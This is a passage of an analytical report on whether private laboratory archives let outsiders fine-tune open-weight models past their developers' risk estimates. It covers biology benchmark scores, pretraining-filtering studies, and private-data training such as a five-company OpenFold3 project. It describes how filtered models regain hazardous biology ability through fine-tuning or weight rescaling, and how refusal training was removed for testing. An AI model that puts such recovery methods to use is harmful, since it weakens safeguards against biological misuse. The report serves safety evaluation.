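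The company did not publish these versions' scores or describe the data it used to fine-tune them. It says only that the models' original training data came from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) uses the same words. "Third parties" could mean a news archive or a chemical company, so these descriptions give little help in checking the first condition, that private data were absent from pretraining.

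The company's own views on biology make the omission more important. It suggests that much biological knowledge consists of specific findings, which a model gets from particular documents and does not infer through general reasoning. It raises this as a reason for hope, since a developer could leave those documents out of pretraining. But if it is right, someone who has the documents could also put the knowledge back, or add findings that the developer never saw. (The company presents this as a hypothesis, and concedes that a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge for itself.)

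Thinking Machines Lab makes a fairly modest claim. It says that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and that neither Inkling model is at the frontier. It also says that its approach will have to change as its models become more capable. Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling accepts images, which already deserves attention because an outsider with labelled photographs of failed experiments could train it on them. OpenAI's point about text-only models does not address that risk.

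### What Meta has disclosed

Developers have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, and their disclosures vary a good deal. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters that can run on a home computer. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta assessed the model against the standards for open-weight models in Meta's safety framework. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks among the areas that the safety work covered.

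NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its developer site, published a separate card with Glimmer's results on six biology and chemistry tests. Glimmer scored lower on all six than Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. On virology troubleshooting questions, it scored 37.0% to Kimi K3's 48.0%. NVIDIA does not mention testing a version fine-tuned to be dangerous. The scores support the claim that Glimmer as released adds little to what was already available, but they are not worst-case results, and Meta may have done more testing than NVIDIA describes.

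NVIDIA also says that Glimmer's training data included information from the developer's own products and services. Private data can therefore give the developer an advantage too, although social media posts probably include few chemical plant records.

Meta followed in October with a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters and is built for coding and autonomous work. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models, and says the model passed release criteria based on the company's scaling framework. Mint does not describe the tests behind those criteria. The bounding claim depends on whether Meta itself fine-tuned the model to be dangerous, and which data it used.

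PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day Meta released the weights. Outsiders can therefore download the training software for free instead of building it, which removes one of the developer's advantages. Someone with a useful private archive still needs the computing power and the skill to prepare the data.

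## How models do on laboratory knowledge that was never published

If the brewery describes a stalled batch to a brewer from another town, she may well guess the cause without seeing the logs. Yeast behaves much the same everywhere, and she has ruined batches of her own. A language model might similarly work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure it has never read. If so, a lot of unpublished data would fail the fourth condition, that nothing else can replace them, and a developer would lose little by not having them.

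OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory skill to help judge whether a model has reached High in biology. It chose them on the hypothesis that novices struggle mainly with practical work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Three of the four use unpublished material, but in two of those the facts behind the unpublished questions may have been published.

### A test made from scientists' own procedures

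TroubleshootingBench is the closest of the four to a test on private records. OpenAI built it in 2025, when outside reviewers of the gpt-oss study wanted a troubleshooting test that no model could have seen in training. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory that did not appear online. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to significantly change at least several steps.

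The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question describes the failed result of performing a step wrongly, often a physical step such as breaking up a tissue sample. The test-taker has to work out the mistake and how to fix it. Wallace and colleagues report that the scientists submitted more than 100 procedures. After the experts checked them, OpenAI kept 52, for a total of 156 questions.

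Twelve other scientists with PhDs answered one question per procedure. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its warning threshold. In a group of twelve, the 80th percentile falls close to the third-best score, so a few people largely determined the threshold.

The threshold is also low. Most of these experts got more than 60% of the questions wrong, although the scientist who wrote each question knew the answer. The answers may depend on things that only that scientist's laboratory had learned, which a private archive would contain. Or perhaps many of the failures described in the questions had several plausible causes and the scientist had only one in mind.

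In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below 36.4%, and o3 scored highest. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship closed model, had reached 48.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 48.4% for Astra, Sol's successor, released in September. Astra refused some of the questions, and its score would be 63.5% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. A version trained never to refuse would presumably score between those two figures.

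In less than a year, models went from performing below a good expert to performing well above one on unpublished procedures. This is fairly strong evidence that a model can contain, or infer, information that is not on the web.

The rise in scores is weaker evidence that the model improved without private data. OpenAI lists its training sources as public information, information from third-party partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. A procedure that a scientist pasted into ChatGPT could therefore be in the training data even if it was never online. The higher scores may come partly from better reasoning and partly from OpenAI's access to private data.

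The scores have also stopped rising. Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, its predecessor from April. OpenAI suggests that the difference may be noise and that the test may be saturated, meaning that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. But the best models still get about half the questions wrong, so saturation would be odd unless something is unusual about those questions. We can't tell from the overall scores whether they are badly written, in which case no archive would help, or depend on the habits of a particular laboratory, in which case they are the questions on which its records would help most.

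### Published procedures are no easier for models

If models depend on having read a procedure, they should do better on published ones. ProtocolQA uses only public procedures, so it allows a rough check. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the original multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions. The human scores come from nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. When models could browse the web, OpenAI blocked sites where they might have found the answers.

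Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, and Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if its refusals are counted as correct. Both did slightly better on the unpublished procedures in TroubleshootingBench. Human experts did much worse on those, with an 80th-percentile score of 36.4%, compared with 54% on ProtocolQA. The comparison is rough, because different experts took the two tests, and the mistakes in ProtocolQA are glaring while those in TroubleshootingBench are often subtle. Still, there is no sign in these scores that models depend on having seen a procedure before.

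OpenAI has described the 54% figure in two ways. In the gpt-oss model card, it calls 54% the "consensus expert baseline" and gives 42% as the median. In the same month, Wallace and colleagues call 54% the 80th percentile. OpenAI still used "consensus" in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, but had switched to "80th percentile" by July.

For another test, Wallace and colleagues define the consensus score as the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each multiple-choice question. That measures a group's combined knowledge, while the 80th percentile is the score of one good expert. The later wording, "80th percentile", is probably right for ProtocolQA, since people who write answers in their own words rarely produce an obvious most common one. If so, Sol did a little better than the median expert and clearly worse than a good one.

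### Questions about what people learn by doing

The third test is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. Some have answers that a person might find only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others concern problems that, in principle, only someone who has tried the procedure would know about. OpenAI has never published the questions, but the facts behind them could still be in a thesis appendix or an old forum post, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model worked out something nobody had written down.

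In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.7% in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, scored 84.1% in July 2026 with refusals counted as correct. Astra scored only 63.3% because it refused so often, but its score rises to 90.0% if refusals are counted as correct. Those two scores are consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes, which would mean Astra was right on about 86% of the questions it answered.

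The gap between 63% and 80% shows that pooling the experts' answers produced a better score than most of them could get alone, perhaps because they had worked in different laboratories and learned different things. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer each question and took the most popular answer, but the score did not improve. The copies had all learned from the same material, so combining their answers added little information. Repeated attempts helped the beginner with the orchard yeast, who could tell when a batch had failed, but taking a model's most popular answer gives it no such feedback.

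The fourth test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a photograph, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI sets its warning threshold at 31%, close to the 80th percentile.

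Recent models score far above that. OpenAI reports 55.5% for Sol and 55.8% for Astra. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol scores about 54%, higher than any human expert. SecureBio measured 57.8% for Astra, excluding questions the model refused. Open-weight models are not very far behind. In the NVIDIA results mentioned earlier, Kimi K3 scored 48.0% on virology troubleshooting questions, though the test conditions may have differed.

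(OpenAI has also changed the human baseline here. In August 2025 it gave the average human score as 40%, on an earlier version of the test. In April 2026 it called 22.1% the median expert's score, and since July it has called the same figure the mean.)

The table shows the latest scores on all four tests. Scores in brackets count refusals as correct.

| Test | What was unpublished | Expert score used as threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
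|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | Procedures and questions | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| ProtocolQA | None of the procedures | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | Questions | 80% | (84.1%) | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% (63.1%) |

Newer models don't always do better on obscure knowledge. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, but the newer Astra scored 61.6%, even with its refusals left out. Since scores on rare knowledge can fall from one generation to the next, a developer can't assume that its next model will learn what private archives contain.

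### Unpublished measurements are harder to guess

A model that understands why experiments fail can often diagnose a failure that its training data didn't describe. Guessing a number that someone measured once and never published is much harder.

OpenAI tested Astra on three sets of unpublished experimental data from outside scientists to look for signs of the Critical level, which concerns experts making something new. One set covers SHP2, a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, a company that develops tests for drug discovery, had measured how 411 small changes to the protein affected its function. OpenAI gave Astra about half of the measurements and asked it to predict the rest.

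Astra's predictions explained about 40% of the variation in the results it had not seen, up from 30% for Sol. OpenAI had set its warning threshold at 60% after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra also fell well short of the thresholds on the other two datasets, which covered how viruses interact with their hosts.

This is decent evidence for the objection to the bounding claim. Astra was given half of a private dataset and still couldn't reliably fill in the other half. A developer that had none of the data would probably do worse. But OpenAI calls its approach to the thresholds preliminary, and the thresholds aren't based on the results of people who took the tests. We also don't have a score for Astra with none of the measurements, so we can't tell how much the half it received helped.

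Predicting how a protein behaves is also very different from helping a beginner follow a known procedure. An archive of measurements could matter a good deal for the Critical threshold but add little for the High threshold, where know-how matters more.

### Can tacit knowledge be learned from text?

The scores above are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that tacit knowledge will protect us because nobody can learn laboratory work from a document. Much of what we call tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down. A scientist may know that one step needs gentler handling than the instructions suggest, and she can explain it in a sentence if asked. TroubleshootingBench contains 156 examples of this kind of knowledge in written form.

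Other know-how consists of manual skill and visual judgment. An experienced brewer can write that the foam looked wrong, but this won't help much if the reader has never seen foam that looks right. Photographs and video could teach some of this know-how, and practice is probably the only way to learn the rest. Written tests mostly miss it because both the questions and the answers have to be put into words, so a model could get full marks while its user still lacked the skill to handle a sample properly.

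Finding out whether models help people do laboratory work requires a trial in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), that assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

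The trial had too few successes to show whether models help. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have nearly erased the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates, calculated from these counts, is roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the chance of finishing by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

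Hong and colleagues got a somewhat clearer answer by pooling the individual tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is compatible with either no benefit or a benefit large enough to matter. The trial also used models from mid-2025, when every model OpenAI tested still scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench.

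Models that outscored many experts on written questions still did not get many beginners through the whole sequence, which is a problem for treating test scores as a measure of danger. The trial doesn't show whether training on a private archive would have changed the result, because no group used a model trained that way. Such training might have helped a lot if the models gave vague or wrong advice at one difficult step and the archive had good records of it, but it might not have helped if the beginners were clumsy or didn't know what to ask.

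### None of these studies measures what an archive would add

To measure a data advantage, you would have to train a model on a large unpublished archive and compare its performance before and after. None of the tests in this section does that, so they only show how much room for improvement is left. A model that scores 84% on the tacit-knowledge questions can gain at most 16 points there, however good the archive. A model that scores 48% on TroubleshootingBench could gain up to 52 points, but the score doesn't show that more text would supply them. The model might need better reasoning instead, or some of the questions might have no fair answer.

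Closed models also earned most of the high scores. An open-weight model that knows less has more to learn from private records, though it may be worse at using them.

As open-weight models catch up, private know-how should add less to them, because they will already have learned or worked out more of it. That doesn't necessarily make the developer's test safer, because a better base model also starts closer to the High threshold and needs a smaller gain to cross it. OpenAI already treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High without any training on a stolen archive, so for an open-weight model like them the bounding claim would not arise. Private records matter most for a model just below the threshold, where a few points could change the decision.

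## Experiments that remove data from pretraining and then give it back

A drug company is unlikely to share its notebooks with AI researchers, but researchers can create a similar gap by removing everything about one subject from a model's pretraining data. They train the model without that data, then fine-tune it on what they removed. Because they know what was missing, they can measure how much restoring it helps. This is the closest controlled test of the situation behind the objection, in which an outsider trains a released model on data its developer never had.

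The best of these experiments also include a twin, a second model that the researchers train in the same way on all the data. That gives three scores: one for the twin, one for the filtered model, and one for the filtered model after it has got its data back. The share of the lost ability that returns is

r = (restored − filtered) ÷ (twin − filtered).

Suppose the twin scores 60 on a brewing exam, and a model pretrained without any text about brewing scores 40. If fine-tuning on the missing books raises the second model's score to 55, then r is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. The 15 points measure how much someone who has the books can improve the model, and r measures how much of the loss from leaving them out of pretraining is recovered by fine-tuning.

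Most of these researchers wanted to know whether pretraining data filtering, the removal of hazardous documents before pretraining, is a good safeguard, so they were hoping for a low r. A high r is also bad news for the bounding claim, because it means that someone with the right data can add a good deal to a finished model. (Here the filtered documents only stand in for data the developer never had.)

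### A language model with a gap in its biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out knowledge related to biological threats, and measured it with a public multiple-choice test whose questions bear on such threats but are harmless in themselves.

The strictest version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In less strict versions, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

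The unfiltered model scored about 43% on the test, and the filtered models scored between 34% and 37%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The filter appeared much more effective when O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each answer without seeing the other choices. On that version, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, about the same as guessing.

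Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at taking multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions without reading them. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions before computing the 43%, but weaker clues probably remained.

Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% across four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for the model trained with the strictest filter and 57.9% for one trained with a gentler filter. Filtering therefore left a fairly specific gap in the model's knowledge, which makes the next part of the experiment easier to interpret.

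Anthropic ran a filtering study at about the same time, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), with a weaker effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing.

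They also had trouble deciding what to remove. One classifier was the best at recognising harmful documents in a trial on synthetic examples, but when they added it to the filter as a second check, the finished model's hazard score rose slightly. Researchers in this field know less about how much of the subject remains in the data than about which documents they removed. Chen and colleagues left recovery by fine-tuning to future work, so their study doesn't show what returning the data would do.

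### What happened when the papers came back

O'Brien and colleagues returned the data by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subject. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. These conditions favoured recovery, because the test's writers had drawn its questions from the same papers.

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the training, reports in its *Deep Ignorance* summary post that every model improved, but the filtered ones remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline. The filtered models therefore recovered some but not all of the lost ability, so r was between 0 and 100%. Neither the post nor the text of the paper gives an exact value.

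A University of Oxford announcement (2025) gives a less careful account of this result, quoting Casper as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." But the scores rose, so the model evidently had some basis for learning.

A later study of protein models errs in the other direction by describing 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance. EleutherAI's account is more reliable because EleutherAI ran the experiment.

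O'Brien and colleagues also ran a control directly relevant to the bounding claim, repeating the same training on Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the hazard test did not improve. Both runs used the same method and computing power, so the data made the difference. This is good evidence that skill and compute can't replace missing data, though it is a fairly easy case, because a developer trying to make its model dangerous would choose text closer to the subject than Wikipedia.

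In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers with false information and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. They expected this to make the filtered models even more ignorant, but the false papers often raised the models' scores. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, part of the gain from the real papers may also have come from familiarity with the vocabulary, which would mean the scores overstate how much the models learned from them.

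A model with such a gap can still answer questions when the answer is in its prompt. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models came close to the unfiltered one when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper.

### How much text the recovery took

The 305 million training tokens came from two passes through the collection, so the distinct text was about 152 million tokens, equivalent to about 76,000 laboratory protocols of 2,000 tokens each. A laboratory with a thousand protocols of that length would have about 2 million tokens, or a little over 1% of the distinct text. Even the full collection restored only part of what the filter had removed.

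Small archives can still be harmful. As described earlier, a language model can turn a small set of documents into hundreds of millions of tokens of varied rewrites. Text in the collection also varied widely in value. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, includes an experiment on the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from the same papers, and estimated how much each token helped on the hazard test. They then repeated the training without the most helpful tenth of the tokens, and again without a random tenth.

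Dropping the random tenth raised the model's error by 0.003, while dropping the most helpful tenth raised it by 0.062, about 21 times as much. Most of the collection was evidently redundant or irrelevant. Someone with only the useful part would need far less than 305 million tokens, but the researchers could identify that part only by using the test itself.

Assembling the data costs much more than the computing. The protein study estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full training runs would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues report that the creators of the biology collection spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that gathering good data for such an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which they see as a likely bottleneck.

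The cost of acquiring data probably does protect a filtered model against most attackers. EleutherAI says it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited high-quality data, but hopes it will be enough against "data-scarce actors." But a company with forty years of records has already paid for its data, and a thief only has to steal it, so this cost gives little protection against the holders of private data.

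### Protein models got nearly everything back

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in millions of these strings. Scientists can then use the model to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. To test filtering, they trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, using the design of an existing family, ESM-2. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the pretraining entries. Each filtered model had an otherwise identical counterpart trained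 on unfiltered data.

Filtering mainly hurt the models' performance on viral proteins. In the model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats (a unit of prediction error), while the error on other proteins never changed by more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The largest model also became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins.

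Making the model bigger did not make up for the missing data. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved a lot. The filtered model improved only 36% as much on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), although it improved 99% as much on other proteins. A developer with more compute but no viral data would therefore have fallen further behind one that had the data.

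Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of pretraining. On average, the models matched their twins after less than 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. So r was close to 100%, though a few individual tests still showed gaps. The computation cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the ability they regained.

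This is why Maiwald and colleagues call filtering moderately effective but "not durable against fine-tuning with modest computational resources and access to relevant data." The need for relevant data matters most here. They left out the cost of finding it because most viral protein sequences are already public. If the data were private, an outsider without access could not run the same recovery, whatever their budget.

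Related data can partly replace what was removed from pretraining, which weakens the fourth condition for a data advantage but does not refute it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families, and training on the other families did little to help. But when they fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered twin also improved with the same measurements and stayed ahead.

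These results come from one training run per model and measure how well a model predicts proteins, which is much less than causing harm would require. Maiwald and colleagues don't claim to know how much a given gain in prediction would add to biological risk.

Researchers had already tried something similar with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes in 2025 and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But there is no version of Evo 2 trained on the unfiltered data to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability they recovered.

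*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses another study of Evo 2. Scale AI, which took part in that study, says harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. If so, some of what a model appears to learn from the returned data may be knowledge it had already picked up from the data left in pretraining.

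### Why text and proteins may differ

The filtered protein models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts, but the filtered language models didn't, possibly because they were given back less data. O'Brien and colleagues returned text equal to about 0.06% of the language models' original training data, while Maiwald and colleagues returned up to about 0.4% for the protein models.

The tests also differ in how closely they match the training. A protein model is trained to fill in hidden letters, and its main test is to do the same for new proteins from the same families. The language model was trained on research papers and then had to answer questions about them, which is a bigger step. As we saw earlier, training on raw documents can be a poor way to teach a model to answer questions, and varied rewrites work better. O'Brien and colleagues trained on the papers largely as they were,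 and they say that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. The partial recovery they found may therefore understate what a model could learn from the same papers.

Another language-model study, by Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual words and phrases as well as trying the usual method of removing whole documents. One advantage of the finer method is that it catches scraps of a subject inside otherwise unrelated text. (They mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages.)

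The largest model trained without the medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30. The model also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The 7,000 measures how far behind the filtered model was before anyone tried to undo the filter, not how hard the filter is to undo. Rathi and Radford tested recovery separately, by fine-tuning each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as its unfiltered twin. Larger models needed less of this text relative to their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite with proteins, where larger models needed a larger share.

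The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Suppose a small model needs 10 million tokens to recover and a large one needs 50 million. If the small model was pretrained on 1 billion tokens and the large one on 10 billion, the amount needed to recover falls from 1% of the pretraining total to 0.5% as model size increases. If both were pretrained on 10 billion, it rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

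Maiwald and colleagues say the cost of restoring a model could become an obstacle at much larger sizes. Between their two largest models, the cost rose roughly three- to sixfold while the number of parameters rose 4.6-fold. If it grew with the square of the number of parameters from there, restoring a protein model as large as gpt-oss-120b would cost about $120,000. That estimate goes far beyond the data, but the amount is well within the budget of millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker.

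How much fine-tuning a model needs to recover also depends on things other than the missing data. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering with a method that actively suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, and reports that the suppressed models needed substantially more fine-tuning to catch up on medical text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some of the weights in the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model added 8.7 percentage points to the score it reached after a short fine-tuning run. Rescaling adds no facts about biology, so a slow recovery may mean that the model is hard to train in that form, even if the data are valuable.

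### What OpenAI's halved biology data can show

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, one of its closed models, seems to point the other way. gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology, even though OpenAI had halved several of gpt-oss's biology datasets. The two models perform about equally well on general tests, and Wallace and colleagues used the same data to train both to stop refusing before comparing them. They concluded that attackers "may not be able to get quick wins" by giving gpt-oss more biology pretraining.

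The hedge in that sentence is warranted because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways besides their biology data. For example, if gpt-oss was better at learning from its data, that could have hidden a loss in performance from having less of it.

A more basic problem is that removing half the documents on a subject leaves most of its facts in place. Suppose OpenAI kept each document with probability one half. A fact that appears in one document would disappear half the time, but a fact that appears in ten would disappear only about one time in a thousand, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. A fact that appears in no public document, such as the brewery's warm fourth tank, was missing from both models' training data, so comparing them can't show what it would add.

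The *Bergson* experiment shows the same difference. Removing a random tenth of the biology text did almost no harm, while removing the most useful tenth did much more harm. Thinning out familiar material is closer to removing text at random. OpenAI's result is decent evidence that more ordinary biology text would not help gpt-oss much, but very weak evidence about material that gpt-oss lacks entirely.

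OpenAI also removed hazardous biology documents from gpt-oss's pretraining data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It seems plausible that it used the same filters for o4-mini. If so, both models lacked these documents, and the comparison can't show what restoring them would do. Restoring them to gpt-oss would have been the closest equivalent to *Deep Ignorance* on a model that people use.

### A missing subject and a missing secret

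All of these experiments remove a broad subject, whereas a private archive usually adds narrow facts to a subject the model was already trained on. Someone restoring medicine to a model that labels bone cysts as bacteria has to teach it the vocabulary, the basic ideas and thousands of facts. The brewery only has to add facts about its own tanks, which should take much less text, so the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are a poor guide to how large a dangerous archive would have to be.

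The gain from a narrow secret will also usually look smaller. *Deep Ignorance* used 868 multiple-choice questions after removing the easily guessed ones, so a fact that lets a model answer one more correctly raises its score by about 0.12 percentage points. A developer would dismiss that as noise, even if the fact concerned the step where beginners usually fail, as in the orchard yeast example.

The protein study shows how uneven the value of data can be. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, a single family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss in performance, among families with enough proteins to measure. The unfiltered model had performed best on that family, so performance there had the furthest to fall. Someone who looked only at the average would not see that most of the effect came from one part of the missing data.

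A model that knows a field well can also sometimes work out a narrow piece of missing information, as the results on unpublished laboratory procedures suggest. Removing a whole subject, such as medicine, takes away the background knowledge the model would need to do this, so these experiments probably exaggerate how much a typical private archive would add to a capable model. They may not exaggerate what the model would gain from an archive of measurements that it couldn't predict from background knowledge.

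## Models trained on private hospital, financial, engineering and chemical records

Drug companies own archives of that kind, and five of them have now trained an open protein model on theirs. A hospital system, a chip designer and a financial data company have also trained models on their own records. This was ordinary commercial and medical work, so the people involved could publish results. Unlike the filtering experiments, these projects used actually private data.

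### Five drug companies train one protein model

Almost all modern drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. Seeing how a candidate molecule sits against its protein helps chemists work out how to improve it, and several AI models try to predict that position. The models learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 experimentally determined protein structures. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or investigational drug. Drug companies have large collections of their own, which they keep secret.

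Apheris makes software for federated learning, which lets rival companies train a model together without showing each other their data. Each company trains a copy on its own structures and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back an updated model, and the cycle repeats.

AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned a preview version of OpenFold3, an open-source model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. They trained it on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others, according to Apheris' *Insights into the unknown*. The table shows how often each model accurately predicted the contact region between protein and molecule, and how often it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its true position. The scores for Boltz-2, the strongest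 public model in the comparison, come from a Chinese news report, 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026).

| Model | Private structures used | Good contact region | Correct position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 preview | None | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | None | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Joint model | 20,167 | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The joint model beat Boltz-2 by about 11 points on the first measure and 10 on the second. (Apheris claims 11 on both in one place and gives 10 for the second elsewhere on the same page.)

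Newer public data might have explained this, so the project's researchers also trained a control model from the same starting point, using public structures up to November 2025 but no private ones. 网易 reports that the control model did markedly worse than the joint model.

This example from a harmless field shows what a failure of the bounding claim would look like. AlQuraishi's laboratory stands in for the developer, and the control model is roughly the best anyone could do with the laboratory's model and public data. If the laboratory had treated the control's score as a ceiling, it would have been wrong. However, the laboratory worked with the companies, so they did not have to make up for a developer's lead in skill, as someone building a dangerous derivative without such help would.

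Training these models did not take much computing power. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes running 80 Nvidia H100 processors for close to a month, or roughly 58,000 processor-hours. That is less than 3% of what OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model.

The private archive was also fairly small. It held about 8% as many structures as the public archive, yet the share of correct positions rose by more than half, so relevance seems to have mattered more than volume. Apheris says that the companies roughly tripled the drug-relevant data available for training, but this probably overstates the increase. The public count includes only structures with approved or investigational drugs, and many molecules in the companies' own programmes have presumably not reached either stage.

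Researchers at the University of Basel altered the inputs to this kind of model in ways that should have changed the physics, but the predictions stayed almost the same. 网易 describes this as evidence that the models largely memorise their training data, which is a likely reason why relevant examples help so much. A model that relies on having seen similar cases needs more of them, and a developer can't get them by training for longer on the public archive.

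The joint model also got better at predicting the contact between proteins, which nobody had trained it to do. On 443 structures made of several proteins, it predicted this contact well 62.6% of the time, compared with about 40% for a public reference model. This is a benign example of the accidental by-products that Wallace and colleagues worried about.

### How far to trust the OpenFold3 result

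Apheris sells the software that made the project possible, so it has an interest in a good result. The Russian business magazine Инк points out that the work has not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers cannot freely test the model.

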